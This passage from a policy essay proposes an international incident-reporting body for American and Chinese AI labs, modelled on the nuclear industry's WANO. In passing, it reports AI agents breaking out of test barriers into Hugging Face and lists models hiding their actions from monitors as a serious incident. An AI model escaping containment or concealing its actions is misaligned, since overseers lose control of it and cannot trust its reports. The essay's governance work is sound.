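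Labs' interests are less closely tied across borders, because a foreign rival's disaster can bring a lab new business, whereas American utilities gained no customers when Chernobyl exploded. Suppose a Chinese model causes a catastrophe, and governments are equally likely to restrict all frontier AI, which would cost an American lab $20 billion, or to ban only Chinese models, which would bring it $5 billion in new sales. The American lab's expected loss is $7.5 billion, compared with $20 billion if restrictions on every lab were certain.

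Labs also have more to hide from one another than utilities in different countries do. An OpenAI researcher who spent two weeks inside DeepSeek might learn a training method worth billions of dollars and would return to OpenAI knowing it. Full peer review by competitors is therefore unrealistic for now, even within one country.

A narrower review might be acceptable. Visitors could ask who has the power to stop a release, how the lab monitors its agents and what happens when an employee reports a problem, without seeing the weights or the training code. WANO's reviews had a similar limit, which is why they did not cover Fukushima's sea wall. An AI review that left out the model could miss an equally important danger, so it would have to supplement tests of the model.

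Governments would be harder to persuade than they were in 1989. They could then let engineers visit a power station without showing them a weapons plant, but the same AI model can write software for a shop and attack a power grid. Under export controls like those of June, a visit by Chinese engineers would at least need permission. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the US.

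The labs' politics are another obstacle. Capacity reports that at the G7 summit, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for limits on the chip trade that would exclude China. A Chinese lab might reasonably hesitate to share its safety problems with a company that wants to deprive it of chips. But WANO kept working with India after the American nuclear regulator broke off contact, so a body of companies can sometimes keep cooperating when governments can't. An AI safety body would have to stay out of the argument over chips, as Bessent's negotiators did.

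### What labs could copy first

Some of WANO's methods need much less trust than peer review:

| WANO's method | Could AI labs copy it now? |
|---|---|
| Incident reports | Yes, if they leave out details that would help an attacker |
| Exchange visits | Yes, between safety staff in a third country |
| Regional centres | Yes, building on existing industry groups |
| Shared performance data | Partly, because labs don't yet measure the same things |
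| Peer review | Only within narrow limits, and probably not at first |

Incident reports are the best place to start, because a lab can learn from another lab's accident without learning how to build that lab's model. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a safety test, for example, every lab that tests agents had reason to check its own barriers. A useful report would describe how the agents got out, what warning signs staff had missed and what fixed the problem. If the incident involved a software flaw, the lab would wait to share the report until the software's owner had repaired the flaw.

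Exchange visits could begin on neutral ground. Safety staff from four or five companies could, for instance, spend a week in Singapore working through past incidents. This would avoid the question of who may enter whose office, and people who had met would be more likely to call one another when something went wrong.

Regional centres would let a Chinese lab deal with a Chinese office. The Frontier Model Forum could provide the American centre, and China's AI Industry Alliance, which organised the Chinese commitments, could provide the Chinese one. Each centre would collect its members' reports, remove trade secrets and send the rest to the other centres, so no lab would have to hand anything directly to a foreign competitor. A member that fell out with one centre could also move to another instead of leaving the body, as Ukraine's nuclear operator did in 2022.

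AI has had no accident comparable to Chernobyl, so labs may not see much reason to join yet. Drafting the agreement now would still be worthwhile, because a text that lawyers on both sides had already approved could be ready to sign within weeks of a serious accident, before the fear faded.

### A minimal first agreement

The first agreement could cover nine labs: four American, four Chinese and Mistral. Each would promise to do the following:

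- Report serious incidents to its regional centre within a week, and confirm every three months that it has reported them all, even if there were none.
- Send safety staff to two joint meetings a year.
- Test the same published model every six months and compare the results with those of the other labs.

The agreement would have to list what counts as a serious incident, which could include a model breaking into an outside computer system, a model hiding its actions from the people monitoring it, and the theft of a frontier model's weights. The quarterly confirmation would deal with a problem WANO had for two decades, when some operators never reported anything.

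The shared test would use an open model such as GLM-5.3, so no lab would have to reveal anything of its own. If American labs found that the model succeeded at a set of hacking exercises 50% of the time and Chinese labs found 5%, they would know that their methods differed. They could then work out why, using harmless exercises to avoid teaching each other to attack real systems. If the results were close for several models in a row, each government would have some reason to accept the other's tests.

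The agreement would not cover weights, training methods, inspections or chip exports, and no lab could delay another's release. Both governments would have to confirm in writing that sending the reports was legal. Without that confirmation, a cautious lawyer at Google might advise staff to send nothing, in case it broke export controls or antitrust law.

It would also be cheap. Three centres with ten staff each, at Thomas's rate of $1 million per engineer, would cost $30 million a year, or about $3.3 million per lab. In return, each lab would learn about failures at other labs that it might otherwise repeat. A lab might join for that alone, even if it cared little about its rivals' safety.

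After two years, outsiders could judge the agreement by signs like these:

| | Encouraging | Discouraging |
|---|---|---|
| Members | The strongest Chinese labs have joined and stayed | Only labs well behind the frontier take part |
| Reports | Labs in every region have reported real incidents | Nearly all reports come from one country |
| Honesty | Labs had already reported most incidents that later became public | Other labs first learn of incidents from the news |
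| Learning | Labs can name changes they made because of a report | The same failure keeps recurring at different labs |
| Tests | Results for the same model are close | Results differ widely and nobody can explain why |
| Politics | Reports continue through a dispute over chips or Taiwan | Reports stop when relations worsen |

The most revealing measure would be how honestly member labs report incidents. If ten serious incidents at these labs became public and the labs had already reported eight of them privately, the system would be working fairly well. If they had reported only two, the centres would be missing most serious incidents. The centres would have to publish these totals, though not the reports themselves, so that outsiders could check.

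The number of members would be the least revealing sign, since Fukushima's operator also belonged to WANO. If the other signs were good, a few labs could volunteer for pilot reviews, as eight nuclear plants did in the early 1990s. The reviews might start with a topic that gives away few secrets, such as how a lab decides which incidents to report.
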